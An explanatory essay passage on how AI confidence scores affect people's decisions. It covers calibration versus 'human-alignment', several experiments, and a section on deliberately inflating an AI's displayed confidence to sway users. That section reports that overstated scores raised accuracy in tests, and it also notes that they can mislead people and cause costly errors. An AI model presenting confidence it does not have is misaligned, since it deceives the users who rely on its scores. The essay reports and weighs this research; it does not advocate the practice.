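Among the answers a user doubts, those with higher scores can be right less often, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated and her own view is informative. For example, she may doubt an answer scored 80% only when she has seen a page of the contract that the system hasn't.

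If she can't check, and a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, she should act whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The best policy earns 84 points by setting aside only the 20 doubted answers scored 80%, even though she would still act on doubted answers scored 60%. If her trust always rises with the score, she can earn at most 80 points, by acting on everything.

The researchers call the remedy human-alignment, meaning that the chance of an answer being right should never fall when the score or the person's confidence rises. A system can achieve this through multicalibration, with groups defined by the person's confidence. In the example, it would show 90% or 64% for answers she believes and 40% or 56% for answers she doubts. It would need to know her view before showing a score. If the system doesn't ask, a user can still form her own view first and track how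 often her doubts are justified.

The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. The researchers also examined data from four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. People did better with advice than without it on all four, but they did better than the advice alone only when recognising cities, the task with the best alignment. The four tasks differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence, and the researchers advise caution.

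In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) report an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability and could change their guess. The researchers chose which cards to show so that participants' confidence fit well or badly with the AI's. When people's first guess was not the best one, a better fit raised the share who ended with the best guess by at least 15 percentage points.

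The groups saw different selections of cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner comparison kept the worst-aligned group's cards and adjusted only the AI's scores to account for people's own confidence, which improved final guesses by about 2 points. The objection to relying on calibration alone is therefore sound, but adjusting the scores had a small benefit in the only direct test.

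### Deliberately inflated confidence

Some evidence suggests that a developer could help people by making confidence scores less accurate. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) used the same four tasks. Its "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and the confidence shown was roughly calibrated. People often left their answers unchanged after seeing the advice, even though it was usually better than their own judgement. On the paintings, for example, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone were right 64%.

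The researchers built a model of how people respond to advice and used it to find the display that should lead to the most accurate final answers. That display overstated the confidence. In experiments with new participants, it raised final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When the researchers repeated two of the tasks in Britain, people who saw the inflated confidence improved more than people who saw the original, by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings and 1.7 points on the cities.

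Inflating the confidence scores helped because people were giving good advice too little weight, and the gains were larger on tasks where the advice was more accurate. If the adviser were less accurate than the user, inflated scores would push the user towards mistakes. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead people and say it isn't ready for practical use. They didn't test experts, or people who use the same system long enough to learn that its scores are too high.

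In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people practised judging probabilities with a highly accurate AI, then took a test without it. The display that described the AI most accurately was not necessarily the best for their learning, which is a reason to design training tools differently from tools for making decisions.

Participants in the 2022 experiments could only keep or change their answers, not pay to check them, and a wrong answer cost them at most a small bonus. If a user can check an answer for 5 and loses 200 per error, showing her 99% instead of the accurate 90% removes her reason to check, and she loses 7,500 more over the 500 answers. No single inflated score would suit users with different costs either, but each user can compare an accurate score with her own threshold.
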